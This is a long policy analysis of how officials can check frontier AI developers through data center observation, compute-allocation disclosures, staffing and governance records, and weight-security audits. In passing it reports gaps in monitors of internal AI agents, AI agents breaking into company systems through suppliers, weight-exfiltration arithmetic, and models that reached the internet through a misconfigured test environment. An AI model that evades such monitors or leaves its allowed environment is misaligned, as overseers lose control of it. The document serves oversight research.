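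Grid operators may learn about new sites sooner. Federal regulators have approved a proposal that requires utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The proposal covers PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. With cooling, the cluster in the example would draw 50 to 59 megawatts at its peak, so it would only just qualify.

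States and utilities are also trying to weed out speculative requests. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes large-load tariffs, which are special rates and contract terms for very large customers. A request that costs money to keep open is better evidence that somebody will build. According to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), the US Energy Department wants a way to track continuously whether projects start, shrink, or are delayed or cancelled. The goal is to charge the right customers for new power plants, but an agency that follows AI could use the same records.

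### Who uses the machines, and for what

Companies often train models in data centers they don't own. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from some of them under terms that are often secret. For one site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* identifies ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips.

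A site can also change users without looking any different from above. On May 6, 2026, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1, a cluster of more than 220,000 GPUs in Memphis. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was taking the entire site and that SpaceXAI's own models would keep running on Colossus 2. Two weeks later, a SpaceX securities filing, quoted by Willison (2026), showed that Anthropic was also renting part of Colossus 2. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so the users could change again in much less time than it takes to construct a new building.

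An observer can't tell from a data center's electricity use whether it is training models or serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that these data centers draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, and attributes the unused capacity to idle time and maintenance.

Outside observers can also miss a training run spread over several sites. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, though they may not share a network. If a developer linked two distant campuses, each would look like a separate, smaller project, and the run could be larger than either campus could support alone.

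### Does a gigawatt mean training?

Belfield argued in 2025 that a one-gigawatt cluster is "really only economical for a frontier training run" because it would be too big for inference (running a finished model for its users). If that were true, an observer could tell the purpose of the largest sites from their size alone.

Colossus 2 is the best test, since it is well over a gigawatt. According to the SpaceX filing, the company was training its Grok 5 model there while renting out some of the capacity. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor as users of the site. How Anthropic uses its share is not public, but the site clearly isn't reserved for one company's training run.

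Colossus 1, at just over 300 megawatts, is too small to test the claim directly. But it shows how readily a cluster can switch to inference, because Anthropic planned to use it to improve capacity for its paying subscribers. Anthropic badly needed the machines because its revenue and usage had been growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, and it had planned for tenfold.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a huge data center can serve language model users from far away, because data transfer times matter much less for language models than for applications such as video games.

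Training runs have also used less power than the sites can supply. At 2.1 kilowatts each, GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 or so GPUs would draw about 210 megawatts, a quarter of Abilene's current IT power. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next. A single run on all of them would use all the IT power of a site the size of Abilene, so Belfield may turn out to be right about how large training runs become. For now, a gigawatt site shows that somebody could train a frontier model there, but it is weak evidence that anyone is doing so.

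### Should locations be public?

Belfield also considers the objection that naming the cluster used for a training run could invite cyberattacks. He replies that it will become increasingly obvious where frontier training takes place, and that satellite images can already show power sources such as gas turbines on the site.

Outside observation works well for the buildings, since, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes, the public can already browse Epoch AI's map and SemiAnalysis sells similar data to companies.

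The answer is weaker for individual runs. If the largest sites have several users and do several kinds of work, it isn't obvious which site holds a new model's weights in a given month. That information would be useful to a spy or saboteur, and to the agency trying to stop them. Governments could publish each large site's location, owner and power capacity, but keep confidential which site hosts which run. They would have to get that information from the developer, as a rule proposed in the United States in 2024 would have allowed.

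### What officials can learn from a construction site

Construction gives governments longer notice than training plans do. At Abilene and New Carlisle, the first buildings began operating about 16 months after construction started, while a developer may settle the details of a training run only weeks before it starts. Anyone with access to images and permits can check the estimates. The method also works in countries where an agency cannot demand records, though fewer permits are available there.

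Power estimates for well-documented sites are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4. A wrong guess about which chips a site uses can more than double the error in its estimated computing capacity, and estimated opening dates can be months off. The most serious error is missing a site, since even the best public database covers only about half of the world's capacity.

Officials can use this information to plan power supplies and physical protection, and to decide which companies to question. They can also use an outside estimate of a site's capacity as the independent figure required for Belfield's cross-check. If a developer's report doesn't fit that estimate, officials would need the company's own records to find out why.

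## Company records: compute allocation, staffing and governance

Company records, such as job logs, payroll, accounts and minutes, can settle questions that outside estimates leave open. Developers already keep most of these records to pay bills and plan work, so much of the effort of reporting them goes into sorting and checking.

### Four measures from a company's files

Frontier developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, which could speed up other AI developments that concern governments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far this has gone. Some depend on tests of models, such as scores on research tasks, and four come from organizational records. The paper rates how feasible each would be to report and how sensitive the information is.

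| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and seniority of AI researchers, by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding, the job market or a new strategy can change it |
| Distribution of compute among training, experiments, internal use, customers and so on | Moderate to high | High | More efficient methods and customer demand also shift it |
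| Capital share: compute as a percentage of R&D spending | High | Moderate | It rises with bigger training runs and chip prices |
| Permission lists: what AI systems may do, and with how much human review | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |

A falling headcount could mean that AI is doing researchers' work, and a smaller staff has fewer people to notice mistakes. But a steady or rising headcount doesn't rule out automation, because people may become more valuable as long as some step, such as choosing a research direction, still needs them.

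Officials can learn more from a company's compute distribution by comparing the share used to run AI models internally with the share used to run them for customers. If both uses grow at a similar rate, the company may simply be growing. If internal use grows much faster, the company is probably handing more of its own work to AI.

The capital share is the easiest of the four to calculate:

capital share = R&D compute costs / total R&D spending × 100

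It is also easy to misread. Suppose a company spends equal amounts on R&D compute and on researchers, then quadruples its compute spending each year while doubling its payroll. Its capital share rises from 50% to 67% in one year and 80% in two, even if AI does none of the research. Growth that fast is realistic. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

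In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call for a finer breakdown of companies' R&D spending into people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems as researchers. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Separating the two kinds of compute would keep higher spending on experiments from being mistaken for automation.

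Of the four measures, Chan and colleagues pick compute distribution and capital share for confidential reporting to governments. They add two others from their list: how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the company's research. They suggest that governments might receive some of this data only as industry-wide totals. An agency could use such totals to see whether automation is rising, but not to identify which company to contact.

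Lists of what a company permits its AI systems to do by themselves would be a good addition to the paper's measures. By the paper's own account, many of those measures lag because they record automation that has already happened. A company has to decide whether to let an AI system start training runs by itself before the system first does so, and a short notice of that decision could reach an agency before the run begins.

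### Questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues list 15 example disclosures about models that developers use for their own research and infrastructure. The dividing test sorts them as follows.

| Kind | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| Evaluation-independent (10) | How internal models are related to public ones; their share of internal inference; the tasks they do; how long they run without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews; safety measures in place; prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; how the company updates its practices; who has access |
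| Mixed (2) | How staff have stress-tested the safety measures; which worrying behaviors the company monitors and how it plans to respond |
| Test-dependent (3) | Benchmark scores; differences in ability from public models; scores on tests for misaligned behavior |

Two thirds of the list therefore needs no model test. But Charnock and colleagues would ask for four items first, and only two of those come from the top row: the safety measures in place and the share of pipeline changes that people review. They chose items that offer a large benefit with little burden or risk to companies. Compute is not among the four, and they warn elsewhere that public news of a shift towards internal use could lead rivals to do the same.

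Even the items in the top row have limits. A code repository can show that somebody approved a change, but not that they read it. A safety measure can be in place and still have vulnerabilities. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A list of safety measures would have recorded those systems as present.

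Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. California already requires quarterly summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from internal use, but its law doesn't specify which facts about that use they must disclose.

### Publishing how compute is divided

Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The most detailed plan for verifying it comes from people who want to slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every rule on the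 pace of AI needs audited reports like these. For example, if a law delayed the internal use of new models, somebody would have to check that none of a company's chips were running a delayed model.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure in four steps.

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. Research jobs also need their code and datasets, and links to any AI agents they started or that started them.
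2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it has labeled as non-capabilities work, drawn in proportion to their compute.
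4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

A sample of 30 is enough to catch large-scale mislabeling. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled category were mislabeled, the chance that none of the 30 draws would include any of it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only 2% were mislabeled, that chance would be about 55%. Both figures assume that a reader can recognize a mislabeled project from its description.

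Dean and Larsen give two invented disclosures, one for a company at full speed and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research. A blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the full set of figures for the second.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
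| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total counted as capabilities | 66% | 20% |

The total in the last row is slightly higher than the line for capabilities R&D, apparently because it includes customer use that the company later trains on. That use is 2% of compute in the first example.

Anthropic has published a partial disclosure of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's estimates that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026. The full-speed example has almost the same split, with 4 of 68 parts of R&D compute going to work other than capabilities. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share doesn't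 measure the company's overall safety effort. A single week can also be unusual, such as when a large training run has just started or stopped.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then, but this is not a measured error rate. If it means 6% of all compute, an auditor could easily tell the two example companies apart, but a company that reported 20% could really be using 26%.

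### What counts as capabilities research

The weakest step is sorting work into safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count this as capabilities work, because they include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They admit the category has many edge cases.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that experts would apply in the same way and that companies couldn't escape by renaming projects. They start from the simplest option, counting everything an AI company does, and exclude some narrowly defined safety and product work so that a cap wouldn't also restrict safety research and customer access. In doubtful cases they prefer to count an activity as capabilities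 research, because wrongly including harmless work seems to them less damaging than missing work that speeds up AI. Activities that use little compute hardly matter either way.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, since most research will probably be a mixture of the two. It proposes requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from compute they claim to use for safety research. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay for the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the work had been published.

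This replaces a hard judgment about research with a simple check of records. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best code to keep it from leaking, which could make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore start with a small requirement, such as 5% of compute, and raise it if the published work proved useful for safety.

### Ways around an audit

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the company is using the compute visible to the auditor the way it says it is, and that there is no other compute.

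Outside evidence mostly helps with checking whether a developer has reported all its compute. An auditor could compare Epoch AI's estimate of the developer's total compute with chip purchases and cloud invoices. Such estimates are too rough to use alone. If an estimate is accurate only to within a factor of 1.4, it will not reveal that a tenth of the chips are missing from a report. A company could also run work on another firm's machines, so an auditor needs to see contracts as well as chips.

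A company can misreport without planning to deceive, because a cap gives its staff a reason to choose the more convenient label for every borderline project. Dean and Larsen also worry about misreporting that the company's leaders don't know about. They want the disclosures moved into financial reports or another channel that carries real legal liability, which would give chief executives and boards a reason to check the figures themselves.

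### Two figures from Anthropic

Anthropic has published two different measures of Claude's work that readers may confuse, one of code and one of AI research. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that, by its measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

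The first figure is a count that an auditor could repeat from Anthropic's code repository, if the company's tools record which contributions came from Claude. The auditor would need to know what counts as a contribution and how the company treats code that a person has edited, but wouldn't have to judge the code's quality. A false statement in a securities filing can also have legal consequences.

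The second figure is based on ratings, in which "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic applied the definition. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and organized them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings.

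Under the dividing test, the share of code is evaluation-independent and the 26% is a mixed disclosure. An outsider could confirm that the 15,000 tasks came from real records, but would still have to trust Claude's judgment of its own work. People could check that judgment by rating a random sample themselves. With 400 tasks, the sampling error on a 26% share would be about 4 percentage points either way, small enough to expose a serious bias in Claude's ratings.

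The two figures are compatible because a researcher can choose the question, design the experiment and let Claude write all the code. A government that saw only the 90% figure might conclude that AI was running Anthropic's research. Over 90% of the research involved AI at the level of "collaborates" or higher, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Some exact counts are hard to interpret. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. These review figures are more useful because they show, without any model test, that people read only about one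 flagged transcript in 2,000.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Neither figure shows whether Anthropic's research has become faster. METR tried to find out in an assessment it published on November 5, 2026. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, doing the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time jobs (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. They also reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, employee surveys, and data on training compute and staffing (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

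METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

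The main result therefore depends on tests and has the weaknesses of benchmarks. The records helped explain why progress had sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to rely on METR's view unless, like an agency with the power to read the full version, they can form their own.

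Anthropic's risk report from August shows how a public version can leave out useful detail from the private one. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but only someone who had seen both versions could know how close the company's estimate was to two.

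### Staff, sign-off and boards

Payroll and organization charts can confirm how many people work on safety, once the company and the official agree on who counts. Chan and colleagues would leave out staff who build products on top of existing models, along with business, marketing and legal staff. But the same headcount can provide less oversight as the workload grows. If forty people review ten times as much AI-written code as before, each change gets a tenth of the attention. The number of reviewers is more useful when the company also reports how much code there is to review.

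Minutes and approval forms show who signed off on a release, when, and whether anyone objected in writing, but not whether the person who signed off could have refused. A release that someone stopped, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence of that. Timestamps can also confirm that a company followed a procedure. Charnock and colleagues cite the 24-hour window Anthropic set aside for alignment testing before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. Logs could prove that the company waited 24 hours, but whether that was long enough depends on the quality of the tests.

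A company's charter and bylaws set out what its board may do, but the board can't always do it in practice. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

OpenAI has published a policy on how employees can raise concerns. An official could confirm that a company has a whistleblower channel, count the reports and measure how long the company took to answer them. If there were no reports, the official wouldn't know whether staff had nothing to report or didn't trust the channel. Confidential interviews could help settle that, and they don't require a model test either.

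### A promise of 20%

A promise OpenAI made in July 2023 shows why records of compute matter. The company announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

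Former insiders provided the evidence about ten months after the promise. Job logs could have shown the shortfall much sooner, but only if OpenAI had said how to calculate the 20%. Spread evenly over four years, it came to 5% of the July 2023 amount each year. If the company's compute tripled in a year, that would be less than 2% of the new total. A team could get exactly that amount and still have far less than most readers of the announcement probably expected. An auditor can check such a promise only if it states the total, the period and the kind of work that counts.

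### What value should trigger action?

Bodkin and colleagues object that it is unclear what value of any of these measures would show that the risk has become excessive. They point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published metrics would trigger limits.

Lifland gives the example of capping AI research and development at 10% of compute, and Larsen and Dean discuss a 15% cap. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal would require companies to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. IFP, a Washington think tank, would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to shift resources towards spreading existing AI or making automated research safer.

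These proposals show that a trigger can be written down, but not which number is right. The three caps differ by a factor of three, although overlapping groups of people proposed them within about four months, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of their plan. Anthropic does have a threshold for the result of automation, based on compressing two years of past AI progress into one. The dispute over 1.97 shows that even a clear number leaves room for argument when the measurement is uncertain.

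Bodkin and colleagues prefer a different trigger, the comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. The audit doesn't require testing a model, but the auditor has to grade the answers, so the outcome involves judgment. The audit is also narrower in scope, because a team could understand everything it does and still be moving dangerously fast.

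The objection is strong against using these measures to limit research automatically but weaker against reporting them, because asking a company a question requires much less certainty than stopping its work. If the share of compute going to internal use of AI doubled in one quarter, an agency could ask the company why, and a false alarm would take up a few meetings.

### How early, how reliable and for what

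Companies have these records almost immediately, so any delay comes from processing and publication. Anthropic's compute figures for the week ending July 20 came out 59 days later. Reporting every two weeks would shorten the delay, and companies could tell an agency about changes to permission lists or approval rules before they take effect.

Outsiders need access to the records to check them. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. If the evaluators can report directly to a government, officials won't have to depend on a redacted public version.

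Counts of staff, approvals and GPU-hours should contain only small errors if the logs are complete. Larger errors come from sorting work into categories, especially safety and capabilities research, and from ratings such as the 26%. Officials should therefore ask for the underlying job categories as well as the final shares.

With this information, an agency can find out whether a company has kept a promise, notice if it is automating its research faster than before, and decide where to send evaluators first. The agency can't conclude from a large safety team or budget that a particular model is safe.

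## Weight security: stated arrangements and tested ones

An inspector can establish who has access to a model's weights, where the company keeps copies, and whether staff need a hardware key to log in. But finding out whether these arrangements would stop a given attacker takes security testing, in which skilled people try to break in.

Security testing is much older than model evaluation and has a clearer measure of success, which is whether the testers reach the weights. Servers also don't behave differently during a test, as a model might, although administrators who notice the test might act differently. But a successful break-in shows that the weights can be reached, while a failed one, like a model test that finds nothing, is weaker evidence that they can't.

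### What a thief would gain

Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

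Theft also removes the developer's control over how people use the model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. The same agenda warns that a rival country could erase years of technological advantage by stealing weights. The estimate of years may be too high for now. *After Mythos*, a security playbook from the think tank IAPS, puts China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so a theft today would save a Chinese developer months of work.

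Governments also worry about tampering. Belfield quotes a US Commerce Department bureau, which wrote in 2024 that hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model. The bureau added that the government could hardly rely on a model without knowing how well its developer protects it. RAND's report covers only copying, but *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for voluntary US standards that would also cover unauthorized changes to a model.

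### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national security officials. It listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker each should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Some measures an inspector could confirm | Some of the testing RAND recommends |
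|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive access | Outside reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, two independent layers of security | An elite outside team with access to designs and code |
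| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers | Attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers | A search for software flaws that nobody has reported |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, so a single finding can show that a company falls short. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. An inspector who found one such laptop could rule out SL2 without attempting a break-in.

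It is harder to show that a company has reached a security level. Independent layers of defense are one example. If each layer stopped 90% of attacks (an invented figure) and the layers failed independently, two would let through 1% and four would let through 0.01%. But if one administrator's account opens all four, the company effectively has one layer. An inspector can count the layers in a design document, but someone has to test the account to find out whether it opens them all.

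Limits on outgoing data raise a similar problem. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a thief could send out one megabyte per second unnoticed, copying it would take 23 days. RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls that assumption into question. If the thief could shrink the file tenfold, copying would take a little over two days. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and how much they would burden legitimate users.

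An official can use access lists to count the people authorized to access a model's weights, but can't tell from the count alone whether it is too high. Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless very few people, perhaps in the low tens, have that authority. Others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

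Others have since tried to make it possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers, that is writing a standard for SL5. A first version of an SL5 standard focuses on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

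RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods behind AI progress and lists 44 ways to steal them. Methods are harder to contain than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation, so a company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of what makes its next model better.

### What developers say about their own security

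Developers rarely state their current security level. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said nobody had published this information, and the speaker could offer only a personal estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, while others have made no public security commitments.

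Some commitments apply only in the future. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises measures based on RAND's report "if and when" it sees evidence that its models have certain dangerous abilities. These measures are meant to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. A test that misses a dangerous ability would therefore also delay protection of the weights. Some protections, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years, so starting them after a worrying test result would be too late.

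Anthropic has said more about measures already in place. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protections against sophisticated non-state attackers, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It did not claim to be secure against the most capable states.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. That is an outsider's estimate, and no public audit appears to confirm that any frontier developer has reached a particular RAND level. In October 2026, METR found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, which suggests that a safeguard a company describes may not fully work.

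### Audits, certificates and attempted break-ins

Companies and their customers have long used several kinds of outside check, and each answers a different question.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | That listed controls existed and staff followed them in the cases examined | Systems outside the audit, and attacks the list doesn't cover |
| Certification | That an approved assessor found the company met a named standard | Changes since the assessment, and whether the standard is demanding enough |
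| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers could get in within the agreed time and rules | Routes the rules excluded, and attackers with more time or money |
| Bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws | That outsiders found particular flaws | Flaws nobody looked for or reported |

RAND includes general standards in its security levels. SL4, for example, requires compliance with FedRAMP High, a US standard for cloud services that handle sensitive government data. But RAND adds many measures specific to weights, so a company could be certified to FedRAMP High and still fall well short of SL4.

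A single clean penetration test is also weak evidence that a system would withstand repeated attacks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a test that makes one attempt would probably find nothing, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 64%.

The quality of the test matters as much as its result. For SL3, RAND wants well-funded testers who also examine what a dishonest employee could do. An official can confirm from contracts and reports who did the test, how long they had, what the company put off limits, and whether it has fixed what they found. A company that gave its testers one week and excluded its suppliers has learned little about what a thief could do with more time or by going through a supplier.

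### Ways in through suppliers

The best-documented outside test of a frontier developer's defenses in 2026 came from Cathedral, a startup working under Anthropic's bug bounty program. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic confirmed limited access.

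The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post, gives both sides' accounts. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software and reached meeting notes, pay details and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It said the researchers did not reach the weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

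Cathedral presented the result as evidence of a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defenses around vital American technology. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the program's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and called the problem significant. He said outside software is a difficult problem for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed it better.

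The test doesn't establish whether a thief could have taken Anthropic's weights. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the minimum, so it may have stopped earlier than a thief would. But the result exposes a weakness in one part of SL3, which requires suppliers' security to match the company's own. The Slack conversations may also contain the research methods that RAND's 2026 report is about.

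Outsiders had already used a supplier's access to reach an Anthropic system in April. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum started using Claude Mythos Preview through a system reserved for Anthropic's vendors. One member had access through a job at a contractor. Using a model this way is much less serious than copying it, because the developer can cut off a user but can't recall stolen weights.

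A mistake can have the same effect as a break-in. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left draft documents in an unsecured data store, including details of an unreleased model. The company said the drafts didn't involve its core infrastructure or security architecture. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured and let them reach the internet. Anthropic called this "a failure of operational security". Trying to reach the internet from inside that environment would have revealed the mistake beforehand.

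None of these cases involved stolen weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak doesn't count as a theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence of good security, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

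### When attackers improve

In 2024, RAND estimated what attackers could do and warned that some attacks might become much more feasible. AI has since made many of them easier. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra later met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

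Government systems are affected too. In June 2026, a US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this happened in a red-team exercise, not an outside attack. Those systems had presumably passed earlier security reviews, which had either missed the flaws or taken place before they appeared.

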